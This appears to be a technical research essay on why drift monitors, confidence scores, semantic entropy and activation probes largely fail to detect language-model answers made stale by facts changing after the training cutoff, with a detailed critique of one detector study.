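The choice of reference window can reverse the signal. Lin and Mishne (2012), in *A Study of "Churn" in Tweets and Real-Time Search Queries (Extended Version)*, compared each five-minute window of Twitter searches with the one before it. After Steve Jobs's death, the divergence between neighbouring windows dropped sharply because so many people were searching for the same thing, and within hours it was close to the previous day's pattern. A monitor that compares neighbouring windows and raises an alarm only when the divergence rises could miss such an event.

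Bursts also fade. In *Geospatial Dynamics of Online Attention to Nuclear Power in Japan*, Sun, Kurosaki and McLellan (2026) used Google Trends to track searches about nuclear power plants after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. Interest fell to half its peak in about a week and to about 20% of its peak in five weeks, at a similar rate near the plant and far from it. In West and colleagues' data, mentions of a public figure in the news peaked at a median of about 95 times their usual level, then dropped steeply until about day 30. Both studies cover extraordinary events, and neither tracks questions to an assistant after an ordinary change of office-holder, where the burst may be smaller and shorter. Stale answers do not fade with the burst, so an operator who checks the dashboard two months after the oath may find that traffic is back to normal while "Jerome Powell" is still in the answers.

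Even if the alarm goes off in time, it directs the operator to a cluster of a few thousand queries, and most of the answers in it may be right. The assistant's answers to "What does the Federal Reserve do?" and "Who chaired the Fed in mid-2025?" are as good as before. The extra questions don't reliably show which answers are outdated either. A few days after the Fukushima accident, people began to search for "what is a sievert", but the accident had not changed the definition of that unit of radiation dose. A contested interest-rate decision could also lead more users to ask about the Fed without changing who chairs it.

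A person who reads the queries may do better than the alarm. Gupta and colleagues found that users of their system wanted to know what each cluster was about, so it lists example texts and the most distinctive terms. If "Warsh" suddenly tops the terms for the Fed cluster, an alert reader will guess what has happened. But the new name comes from people submitting queries who already know it, and somebody still has to look it up and check which answers depend on it.

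### The topics move and no fact changes

The topics users ask about shift constantly for reasons unrelated to changed facts. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classified 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025. Programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common at weekends. Relationship questions surged on Valentine's Day, school subjects declined in summer, and programming was much less common in September than in January.

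Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured drift over a longer period in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They split the English prompts into 12 consecutive periods and compared them with MAUVE, an embedding-based similarity score that is close to 1 for matching collections. Random splits scored 0.96 on average, but earlier and later prompts scored 0.54, and similarity fell as the time between them grew. In the 30 pairs of prompts they read, the later ones tended to be longer and to give more detailed instructions, so some of this drift is in how people ask rather than what they ask about. Prompts from different places scored only 0.05, which suggests that launching an assistant in a new country could move an embedding monitor far more than a year of news.

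The premise that the distribution of queries stays the same is false if taken literally, but the general argument still holds because shifts like the one around Valentine's Day don't depend on who chairs the Fed. These shifts do make it harder for the operator to detect a rise in questions about the Fed. If ordinary swings reach 0.011, as in the school example, the threshold has to be higher than that, and it then takes more than about 1,100 extra questions about the Fed in one day to raise an alarm. Comparing Saturdays with Saturdays removes some of the swings, but not the slow drift in WildChat.

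Gupta and colleagues describe a real alarm of this type. Their system monitored searches on an online design platform, comparing 1.3 million new queries over two and a half months with 500,000 reference queries. Drift rose in the fifth week and stayed high. Most of it came from a single cluster of gibberish and non-English queries, and was caused by a change in how the platform's data pipeline handled them. The alarm was useful to the engineers, but it was unrelated to whether any answer was out of date.

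### Answer lengths of frozen models

Changes in the mix of questions also shift output statistics. If answers average 250 words but answers about the Fed average 40, then 1,100 extra Fed questions lower the mean to about 229 words, even if the assistant words every answer as before.

Operators also track answer length to detect when a provider has changed a model without notice. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists it among the signs of such a change, along with similarity to earlier outputs. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides some evidence on how steady answer length is when a model is supposed to stay the same. It uses data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The study covers 40 nominally frozen models, either dated versions from a provider or models with published weights, each active for at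 least three months between May 2023 and August 2024. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly trend in each model's answer length, holding constant the opposing model, the length of the prompt and whether the prompt was in English.

Only 8 of the 40 models passed the test for stable answer length. The trends ranged from a fall of 22.7% a month, for a small early open model, to a rise of 17.8%. Large models also changed, with answers from Llama 3 70B growing by 5.9% a month and those from Claude 3 Opus shrinking by 3.2%. The test is strict, and some of the trends that failed it could be noise, but 24 of the 40 are more than two standard errors from zero. At the rate of Llama 3 70B, an alarm set at a 10% change would go off within two months.

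Chen and colleagues treat these trends as signs of changes in serving, such as a new system prompt or a different output limit. That is plausible but unproven, because their controls are limited and the longer, more detailed prompts that Seegmiller and Preum found could also lengthen answers. Chen and colleagues do not examine changed facts, but their trends show how much answer length can vary without any change in the facts.

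The researchers mainly studied the voters, who could also mark both answers as bad. For the same pair of frozen models, the share of these votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, which the researchers attribute to voters' rising standards. Outdated answers might explain a little of the rise, since a model frozen in 2023 gets more questions about 2024 wrong as that year goes on. The voting log contains no prompts or answers, so nobody can check this from the log alone.

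### Steady measures while accuracy collapses

Long conversations are a harder test because the input changes at every turn, which gives the monitor something to respond to. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each went through 30 conversations of 100 turns. At each turn the user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked a question whose exact answer a program could compute. In one version the model saw the whole conversation so far, and in the other only the latest turn and a correct summary of the current state.

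With the whole conversation in view, accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns, even when the questions got no harder. With the summary it stayed 0.52 to 0.59 higher. Şenol also computed measures that need no correct answers. Stability is the similarity between several attempts at the same reply, and coherence is the absence of contradictions between one reasoning step and the next. The repeated attempts were complete only for GPT-4o-mini:

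| GPT-4o-mini, whole conversation in view | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Stability rose and coherence fell only slightly, while nearly all the accuracy disappeared. In a separate experiment with 48 short maths tasks, keeping GPT-4o-mini's earlier replies in view cut its success rate from 0.90 to 0.69. An analysis that Şenol added afterwards found that coherence rose in this case. Şenol's explanation is that a model that has adopted a wrong state can reason from it consistently, which makes its replies more alike.

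An alarm set to go off when stability falls would never have gone off. An alarm for changes in either direction might have detected the change, but an operator could not have told from it whether the answers were getting better or worse.

In Şenol's experiments, the user reported every change in the warehouse stock during the conversation, and the model lost track of it. These experiments therefore also do not cover facts that change without the model being told. A model that gives the outdated answer "Jerome Powell" has received no report of a change, and its input may be the same as before the change.

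## What confidence and entropy measure

A fixed model's confidence in the answer "Jerome Powell" doesn't change when Warsh is sworn in as Federal Reserve chair. But if that confidence was already low, a monitor that flags low-confidence answers would catch the outdated answer by luck. How often this happens depends on how operators compute the confidence scores and how training affects them.

### Sequence probability and token entropy

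A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The sequence probability of an answer $s$ to a query $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $N$ tokens, which becomes a sum in logarithms:

$$\log P(s \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x),$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th token and $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. If the model gives "Jerome" a probability of 0.96 and then "Powell" 0.99, the answer has a sequence probability of about 0.95. Long answers get low values because each extra token multiplies in another number below 1, so many monitors divide the sum by $N$. That correction has some empirical success but little theoretical justification, according to Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models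 using semantic entropy*.

Token entropy takes into account the tokens that the model could have written instead. At step $i$, with vocabulary $V$, it is

$$H_i = -\sum_{v \in V} P(v \mid s_{<i}, x)\,\log P(v \mid s_{<i}, x),$$

and a monitor usually averages it over the answer. With 0.96 on "Jerome" and 0.04 on one other token, the entropy is 0.17 (in natural logarithms). With 0.25 on each of four tokens, it is 1.39.

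Confidence and entropy both depend on how uncertain a model is about the wording of an answer as well as the fact itself. A model may split its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", so it can have low confidence and high entropy even when it names the correct capital every time.

### Semantic entropy and stated confidence

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to remove the effect of wording. It takes three steps:

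1. Sample several answers to the same question, with the model's usual randomness switched on. They used ten.
2. Have a language model judge whether two answers imply each other, given the question, and put those that do into one cluster.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster $c$, rescale them to sum to 1, and compute the entropy over clusters:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x), \qquad P(c \mid x) \propto \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x).$$

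If an interface doesn't return the probabilities, the share of samples in each cluster can replace $P(c \mid x)$. Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler version works about as well.

Stated confidence requires no access to the model's probabilities. The operator asks the model how sure it is, and the model replies with a percentage or a phrase such as "somewhat high". In a related method, P(True), the operator asks the model whether a given answer is true and records the probability of the token "true" in the reply.

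### Ten samples

Suppose an operator asks a model ten times in June 2026 who chairs the Federal Reserve. Its training text ends in January, and all ten answers name Powell. "Powell", "Jerome Powell" and "It is Jerome H. Powell" fall into one cluster with probability 1, so the semantic entropy is $-1 \times \log 1 = 0$. If the operator asked for the finance minister of a small country, the model might spread its ten answers over four names, and the entropy would be above zero.

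| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All name the former office-holder | 0 |
| Nine name the former office-holder, one another person | 0.33 |
| Four names, given 4, 3, 2 and 1 times | 1.28 |
| Ten different names | 2.30 |

An operator who flags every answer with entropy above 0.5 would send the answer about the finance minister for review, but not the one about Powell. The Powell answer's entropy of zero means only that the ten samples agree, and it would also have been zero in January, when the answer was right.

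Semantic entropy can rise after a fact changes if the news reached the training text. A model trained on a few weeks of reports about Warsh and many years of reports about Powell might name Powell in six of ten samples and Warsh in four, for an entropy of 0.67. But in that case "Powell" is not a stale answer as defined here, because the fact changed before the cutoff.

### Why stale answers score as sure

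Language models tend to confabulate when their training data contains little about a fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for its first author's birthday, gave three different wrong dates. The paper also shows that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a base model (one that has only learned to predict text) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. By contrast, years of news stories, speeches and encyclopedia entries support the answer about Powell's job, and they were right when people wrote them. The model learned the fact well, so it gives the answer a high probability.

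Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) criticize entropy more generally in *Semantic Energy*, because it compares an answer only with other answers the same model might give, not with the real world. They argue that entropy would track the chance of being right only if the training text matched the world and the model matched the training text. More training can bring the model closer to the text, but when a fact changes, the text no longer matches the world, and the model cannot correct that.

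Kalai and colleagues' framework divides possible answers into valid ones and errors, and the division does not depend on the date. A base model that exactly matched error-free training text would therefore make no errors. But if the correct answer changes after training, the same model can be fully confident and wrong, as when it answers "Jerome Powell" in June to the question of who chairs the Federal Reserve.

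Elbadry and colleagues measured a mean entropy of 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for names already outdated at the cutoff, and 2.93 for confabulations. The outdated names don't quite fit the definition of stale answers used here, but their higher entropy suggests that stale answers are not always as confident as correct ones.

### Calibration holds at a date

Calibration also needs a date. A model is calibrated at time $t$ if, for every level of confidence $c$,

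$$P\big(a = f(q,t) \mid c\big) = c.$$

The $t$ is usually missing from textbook definitions. Suppose a model is calibrated at its cutoff $\tau$, and let $r(c)$ be the share of its answers at confidence $c$ that have gone stale since. Ignoring the few wrong answers that later become right,

$$P\big(a = f(q,t) \mid c\big) = c - r(c).$$

The size of $r(c)$ depends on the topic. Among answers with a confidence of 0.9, only 60% of those about office-holders are still correct once a third of the posts have changed hands, while 90% of those about the heights of mountains are still correct.

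Training explains why the date is the cutoff. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that calibration depends on the distribution of questions and answers used to test it. They also propose a mechanism that makes base models calibrated. If a model is 70% sure of a group of answers that are right only 60% of the time, it could predict its training text better by shifting some probability away from them. Training should already have made such easy improvements. In more than 650 tests on maths and trivia, base models that answered directly, without writing out their reasoning, were nearly always well calibrated. But this mechanism works only on text from before $\tau$, so it gives no reason to expect good calibration in June.

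Researchers who test calibration know that answers can become outdated, and they often remove the affected questions before testing. *Shared Doubt* (2026) filters out questions such as who is prime minister of Japan, because the reference answers may no longer hold, and keeps questions such as who wrote *1984*. *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (2024) has a model judge whether each trivia answer is likely to have changed since its reference year. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) leaves out claims whose truth changes over time and limits its conclusions to particular model versions and test dates.

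It makes sense for calibration tests to use mainly facts that don't change, since "Janet Yellen" would still be marked correct as chair of the Fed in a trivia set with answers from 2017. But an operator can't assume from a good score on such a test that the model is also well calibrated on questions about who holds an office.

### The stated scope of semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They distinguish confabulations from cases in which a model is consistently wrong because it learned a common misconception, gives false answers in pursuit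 of a reward, or fails systematically at reasoning.

Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 at detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact wording and 0.698 for P(True). The test counted every kind of wrong answer, including what the paper calls "consistent errors learned from the training data", which semantic entropy is not suited to detect. Its score for confabulations alone is therefore probably higher.

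Most stale answers fit that excluded class if it is defined by behaviour, but they fit badly if it is defined by cause. The model learned these answers from its training data and repeats them whatever the random seed, so the method has no variation between samples to measure. The cause differs because a misconception was already false when the training text was written, while "Jerome Powell" was true then, and fact-checking the text in January would not have removed it.

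The definition of an outdated answer should depend on the model's behaviour, because that determines what a monitor can detect. This definition excludes some stale answers, such as those that vary across samples. For example, a model trained on little text about a provincial football club may name the coach at its training cutoff in five of ten samples and four other people in the rest. If that coach has since left, semantic entropy flags a stale answer. But it would have flagged the same answer while the coach was still in the job, because it is detecting the shortage of training text.

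### Other research on confident errors

Errors that a model repeats are common and hard to detect with any of these scores. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 extra answers to each trivia or science question and called an error self-consistent if all of them had the same meaning as the model's main answer. Across four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is near or below chance. Some of this drop follows from the definition, since the researchers selected errors with almost no spread, while correct answers could still vary a little. But scores that do not rely on repeated samples also dropped. Sequence probability, for example, fell from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63.

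As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

Tan and colleagues did not separate changed facts from other errors, so their numbers apply to stale answers only insofar as stale answers resemble the errors they measured. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer, which makes a second model a useful check. But two models should share stale answers far more often, since any two trained before May 2026 learned about the same Fed chair.

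Ma and colleagues proposed a replacement for semantic entropy to handle cases where it is zero, meaning that all of a model's sampled answers have the same meaning. In some datasets, nearly half of these answers were wrong. The replacement uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits. If two tokens have logits of 20 and 17, the first gets a probability of 0.95, just as it would with logits of 5 and 2. Ma and colleagues argue that the overall level of the logits contains information about how much training a model has had on the subject, and they treat high logits as a sign of reliability.

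On questions where all samples agreed, semantic entropy necessarily scored an AUROC of 0.50, while the new measure, semantic energy, scored between 0.59 and 0.67. This modest gain on confident errors in general is unlikely to carry over to stale answers, because if high logits reflect plentiful training, a stale answer such as "Jerome Powell" should have very high ones.

Models can also be confidently wrong on questions they are able to answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) kept only questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then asked them in a slightly different setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Of the answers that became wrong, between 10% and 40% had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

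This finding undermines the assumption that errors come with doubt, but it isn't evidence about changed facts. Simhi and colleagues deliberately left out errors in which the model has learned the wrong answer as true, and stale answers are errors of that type. A model with a January cutoff has not learned the answer "Warsh", so it cannot recall it whether the question is asked plainly or by a child.

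### Post-training and overconfidence

People mostly use models that have gone through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training tends to worsen calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports how post-training and the chat format affected calibration in six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into bands of similar confidence. Post-training and the chat format together raised this error by an average of 15.8 percentage points, of which the chat format contributed 2.7, even though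 accuracy rose in all six models. The error rose from 0.06 to 0.42 in Gemma 3 4B and from 0.06 to 0.11 in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

Models also state more confidence in an answer when it is presented as their own than when the same answer comes from a user. The difference averaged 16 to 27 points depending on how the researchers asked, and 8 to 22 points in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When the researchers presented each of a question's four options in turn as the model's own answer, the stated confidences added up to between 198% and 315% on average, though they should total 100%.

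Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the answer as the user's before asking the model how sure it is. This lowers confidence to a more reasonable level, but it would lower confidence in "Jerome Powell" by the same amount in January and in June.

How much post-training damages calibration depends on the kind of training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model and found that training on example answers left calibration mostly intact, while training on preferences between answers damaged it badly. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that further training on example answers restored good calibration in a small Qwen model after reinforcement learning.

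Grading is part of the cause. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores at least as well as one that admits doubt. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that calibration will keep getting worse until developers measure it as routinely as accuracy.

Calibration training can lower a model's stated confidence in its wrong answers. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), Llama-3-8B's average stated confidence in its wrong answers on two sets of difficult questions fell from 0.82 and 0.85 before this training to 0.34 and 0.29 after it.

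All these results concern confident error in general, and most come from models much smaller than today's leading ones. Post-training may further raise a model's confidence in stale answers, because it raises confidence in general. Reversing that effect would only restore the model's calibration as of its cutoff. To lower its confidence in "Jerome Powell", a developer would need the label "Kevin Warsh", and could then teach the model the new answer instead.

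### Should a model be less sure about the present?

A good objection is that nothing in the mathematics of entropy prevents it from rising as an answer ages. A model's training text contains many elections, resignations and deaths, so a well-trained model could learn that office-holders change. Given today's date and its own cutoff, its confidence in "Jerome Powell" should be lower in June than it was in January, and much lower two years later.

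Models need to account for the time that has passed since their training data ended, but by default they behave as if almost none has. In the Stanford study *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues had models continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" and recorded the year at which the most likely verb switched from "was" to "is" or "will". In 13 base models, that year was on average within 10 months of the end of the training data. Assistants that were asked for the current year also named one close to their cutoff.

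Putting the date in the model's instructions may not be enough. In a small model trained to use a line that gives the current year, the line changed the year the model stated in 94.6% of trials but changed the year implied by its verbs in only 1.7%. Among nine other models, Qwen3.5-27B did best, at 100% and 53.3%, so larger models may connect the two better, though the pattern was uneven. van Adrichem and colleagues tested verbs rather than confidence in facts, and most of their target years, which ran from 1900 to 2250, were far from the present. Their results therefore don't show that a model told "June 2026" keeps full confidence in Powell. But a correct reply to "What year is it?" doesn't show that the model has adjusted anything else.

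Claude Sonnet 4's many refusals in LLMLagBench support the objection better, because they suggest that developers can train a model to be careful about recent news. But the questions it declined mention events that are missing from the training text, such as a particular shooting or election result, whereas "Who chairs the Federal Reserve?" contains nothing unfamiliar. Pęzik and colleagues also note that models may make up answers about events long after their real cutoff. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compares models' claims of knowledge with their accuracy on 2,226 facts and concludes that models don't know what they know.

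Suppose a future model correctly lowers its confidence as its knowledge ages. It names the holders of 100 offices, with a confidence of 0.95 in each at its cutoff, and 95 of the names are correct. A year later, each office has had a 20% chance of changing hands, so the model lowers its confidence to 0.76. About 76 of its answers are still correct, so it remains calibrated. The adjusted confidence is much more useful to users, who get a fair warning, and to an operator who wants to estimate accuracy. But the roughly 19 stale answers have the same score as the 76 correct ones, so the score separates the two groups no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5).

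## Detectors tested on outdated answers in six models

A confidence or entropy score that does not respond to a changed fact may still happen to indicate lower confidence in outdated answers than in correct ones, and only experiments can show how often. In the most direct experiment so far, Elbadry and colleagues tested eleven detectors on facts that had changed after the training cutoffs of six models. The first version of their paper, *The Geometry of Forgetting* (May 2026), concludes that methods based on correctness or uncertainty cannot, by construction, detect such changes. The detectors did score close to chance, but even a perfect detector of wrong answers would probably have done little better on this test. The paper's figures also show that entropy contains some information about outdated names.

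### Queries, years and models

The 3,511 queries ask about 1,342 facts of four kinds: who heads a government, who coaches a team, who chairs an organisation and who owns a company. Each query names a year from 2010 to 2026, as in "Who coaches PSG in 2026?", and many facts appear with more than one year. The correct answers come from a copy of Wikidata made on April 27, 2026, which gives the exact date of each change of holder. Elbadry and colleagues left out years in which the holder changed partway through.

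They put the queries to six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models' cutoffs were September 2022 for Llama-2-7B, September 2023 for Mistral-7B, December 2023 for Llama-3.1-8B, and June 2024 for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B. Each model gave one answer of at most 25 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. To compute semantic entropy, they sampled ten more answers per query.

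When queries name a year, a detector could score well just by reading it, because a fact can only have changed since a model's cutoff if the query asks about a later year, such as 2026 rather than 2012. Elbadry and colleagues prevented this by scoring the detectors only on queries about years after each model's cutoff, which leaves 2023 to 2026 for Llama-2 and only 2025 and 2026 for the three models with the latest cutoffs. The restriction is sound, but it shrinks the test for the newer models. Real users also seldom name the year when they ask who holds an office.

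### How the answers were sorted

A program sorted every answer by comparing it with the list of past and present holders. The paper presents five categories, and its appendix adds a large sixth one, "stable-confab":

| Paper's label | Changed since the cutoff? | Whom the model named | Llama-2 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | no | the right holder | 279 | 261 |
| Anachronism | no | someone who had left before the cutoff | 130 | 252 |
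| Stable-confab | no | another wrong name | 1,611 | 2,682 |
| Stale recall | yes | someone who had left before the cutoff | 190 | 18 |
| Obsolete-current | yes | the holder at the cutoff, since replaced | 165 | 19 |
| Confabulation | yes | nobody on the list | 864 | 226 |

Llama-2 named Thomas Tuchel as PSG's coach in 2026. Tuchel had left the club in December 2020, almost two years before the model's cutoff, so this answer counts as stale recall. The same model named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf was governor at the cutoff, and Josh Shapiro succeeded him in January 2023, so this answer counts as obsolete-current, which is what people ordinarily mean by a stale answer.

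The label "stale recall" is therefore misleading, and the paper's main text adds to the confusion by describing these names as correct during training. The appendix gives the exact rule, which matters because all the entropy results for outdated names concern stale recall, and the paper gives none for obsolete-current answers.

A single cutoff date also doesn't separate the two categories sharply. Pęzik and colleagues found that several models have more than one partial cutoff. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), which tests models on successive versions of medical guidelines, reports that accuracy on up-to-date recommendations declines gradually with their date and doesn't drop sharply at the cutoff. If a model's training text about a football club ends a year before the model's declared cutoff, and the coach leaves during that year, the model gives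 the latest name it has seen, but the program labels the answer stale recall. Some answers labeled stale recall may therefore be ordinary stale answers.

Name matching can also cause errors. The program accepts a match on the last name alone, and it treats an ambiguous match as no match, so it counts the answer as a confabulation. The team ran 73 automated tests of this procedure, but such tests catch faults in the code more easily than they catch a name that Wikidata lists under an unusual spelling.

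### Scores of the eleven detectors

Eight of the detectors use only the model's output, and the other three use its internal activations. Semantic entropy probes (SEP) estimate semantic entropy from the activations, without generating extra answers for each new query. SAPLMA is a small neural network trained to tell true statements from false ones. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses unlabeled data to look for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite values.

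The AUROC here is the chance that a detector scores a random query about a changed fact above a random query about an unchanged one:

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.53 | 0.47–0.57 |
| Token probability | 0.52 | 0.47–0.55 |
| Sequence probability | 0.51 | 0.47–0.55 |
| Sequence entropy | 0.51 | 0.47–0.56 |
| Gap between the top candidate tokens | 0.49 | 0.44–0.52 |
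| Answer length | 0.54 | 0.47–0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.54 | 0.52–0.55 |
| Output scores combined | 0.53 | 0.47–0.62 |
| SEP | 0.57 | 0.53–0.75 |
| SAPLMA | 0.53 | 0.47–0.60 |
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.50–0.56 |

These scores are too low for a usable monitor. But a probe that Elbadry and colleagues trained on labels of changed facts averaged 0.89, so the activations contain more information than these detectors extracted.

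The results for single models are imprecise. The 95% intervals for Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2-2B are about ±0.12, so token entropy's 0.57 in Gemma-2-2B could mean anything from slightly worse than guessing to a fairly useful 0.69. A few results are clearly above chance. Answer length reached 0.63 (±0.08) in Llama-3.1, and SEP reached 0.75 in Gemma-2-2B.

The same methods do much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, the task researchers normally use them for. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) reports scores of 0.80 for semantic entropy and 0.85 for SAPLMA on trivia questions with Llama 3 8B. With the similar Llama-3.1-8B, Elbadry and colleagues measured 0.54 and 0.60. Harder questions may explain part of the gap. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) found that semantic entropy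 was the strongest single method on trivia and biomedical questions, yet it scored only 0.70 on a difficult medical set. But the main explanation is probably that Elbadry and colleagues gave the detectors a different task.

### What a perfect error detector would score

Detectors usually have to rank wrong answers above right ones, but in this test they have to rank queries about changed facts above queries about unchanged facts, whatever the model answered. Most answers in both groups are wrong. Across all query years, the models gave the right name for only 8% (Qwen-2.5) to 24% (Gemma-2-9B) of queries about unchanged facts. Many of the questions, such as who coaches the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva, are probably too obscure for models of this size.

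Imagine a detector that ranks every wrong answer above every right one, but cannot tell one wrong answer from another. Suppose that all answers about changed facts are wrong, and that a share $r$ of the answers about unchanged facts is right. A random answer about a changed fact then beats a right answer every time and a wrong answer half the time, so

$$\text{AUROC} = r \times 1 + (1-r) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

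$r$ averages about 0.15 over the six models, which gives an AUROC of 0.58. The best of the eleven detectors averaged 0.57. A score near 0.5 on this test is therefore weak evidence about whether a detector can separate "Tom Wolf" from a correct answer.

This calculation is approximate because the share of right answers may differ in the years after the cutoff. It also assumes that the test included wrong answers about unchanged facts. The appendix calls the stable-confab answers "training-only", which could mean they were left out. But it also attributes the dilution of the CCS score to confabulations about unchanged facts. The entropy figures also suggest that the test included these answers. Most answers about changed facts are confabulations, which have a mean entropy of 2.93, compared with 1.12 for correct answers. If nearly all the test's answers about unchanged facts were correct, entropy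 should have scored far above 0.53.

The errors on changed facts were also mixed. Across the six models, there were 2,139 confabulations, 454 stale recalls and 396 obsolete-current answers. The obsolete-current answers, which are the ordinary kind of stale answer, made up only 13% of the errors the detectors had to find, so a detector that missed all of them could still have scored well.

A cleaner test would compare obsolete-current answers with correct answers about unchanged posts of the same kind, in the same years. Elbadry and colleagues have the data for it. The margin of error on the AUROC would be at best about ±0.06 with Llama-2's 165 obsolete-current answers and about ±0.13 with Qwen-2.5's 19.

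### The entropy threshold

Elbadry and colleagues also examined stale recall separately. They set an alarm at the 80th percentile of entropy and counted the stale-recall answers that fell below it and were therefore missed. They then counted how many stale-recall answers had higher confidence than the median correct answer.

| Model | Stale-recall answers | Escaped the alarm | More confident than the median correct answer |
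|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 190 | 60.2% | 31.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 58 | 39.7% | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 37.3% | 30.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 18 | 72.2% | 35.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71 | 52.9% | 25.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41 | 67.6% | 28.3% |
| Mean of the models | | 55.0% | 30.9% |

Entropy separates stale recall from correct answers to some extent in all six models. A score with no information would let 80% of the outdated names through and rate 50% of them as more confident than the median correct answer, and both figures are lower for entropy in every model. The paper still presents the results as a failure of entropy, and an operator would agree, since more than half of the outdated names get through.

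How well entropy does this depends on the false-alarm rate, and Elbadry and colleagues do not say which answers they used to calculate the percentile. If they used the correct answers, the false-alarm rate is 20% by definition, and the alarm flags 45% of stale recalls. If they used all answers, confabulations take up much of the top fifth because they have higher entropy, so the rate is probably below 20% and entropy would look somewhat better.

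On the first reading, the two averages allow a rough estimate of the AUROC for stale recall against correct answers. About 31% of stale recalls lie in the lower half of the correct answers' entropy range, 24% between the median and the 80th percentile, and 45% above it. If the answers are spread evenly within each band, the AUROC is

$$0.31 \times 0.25 + 0.24 \times 0.65 + 0.45 \times 0.90 \approx 0.64.$$

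Without that assumption, the AUROC could be from 0.48 to 0.80. An AUROC of 0.64 is better than the 0.53 in the main test but still of little practical use. In a log of 10,000 answers, with 100 outdated and the rest correct, the alarm would flag 45 of the outdated answers and 1,980 of the correct ones.

Some of these percentages are based on very few cases. Qwen-2.5's 72.2% is 13 of 18 answers, which is compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 87%. Its 35.2% cannot be a share of 18 answers, because 6 of 18 is 33.3% and 7 of 18 is 38.9%, so that column may use a different set of answers. The appendix also states that a lower percentile lets more stale recalls escape. This is backwards for an alarm that flags high entropy, because lowering the threshold can only flag more answers.

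### Are the detectors blind by construction?

Elbadry and colleagues trained three linear probes on each model's activations, for changed facts, correctness and uncertainty. They found that the probe for changed facts points in a direction almost at right angles to the other two, and infer that any method based on correctness or uncertainty must miss changed facts.

But two detectors can rely on different features of the activations and still give related scores if those features tend to occur together. The team acknowledges this and found small correlations, at most 0.20, between the scores for changed facts and for uncertainty, though most were distinguishable from zero. In Mistral, the correctness score alone separated changed from unchanged facts with an AUROC of 0.71. The year shortcut may have inflated that figure, since the probe for changed facts scored 0.99 in the same comparison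 and only 0.93 with the years restricted. But SEP scored 0.75 in Gemma-2-2B even with the years restricted, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is blind to changed facts by construction.

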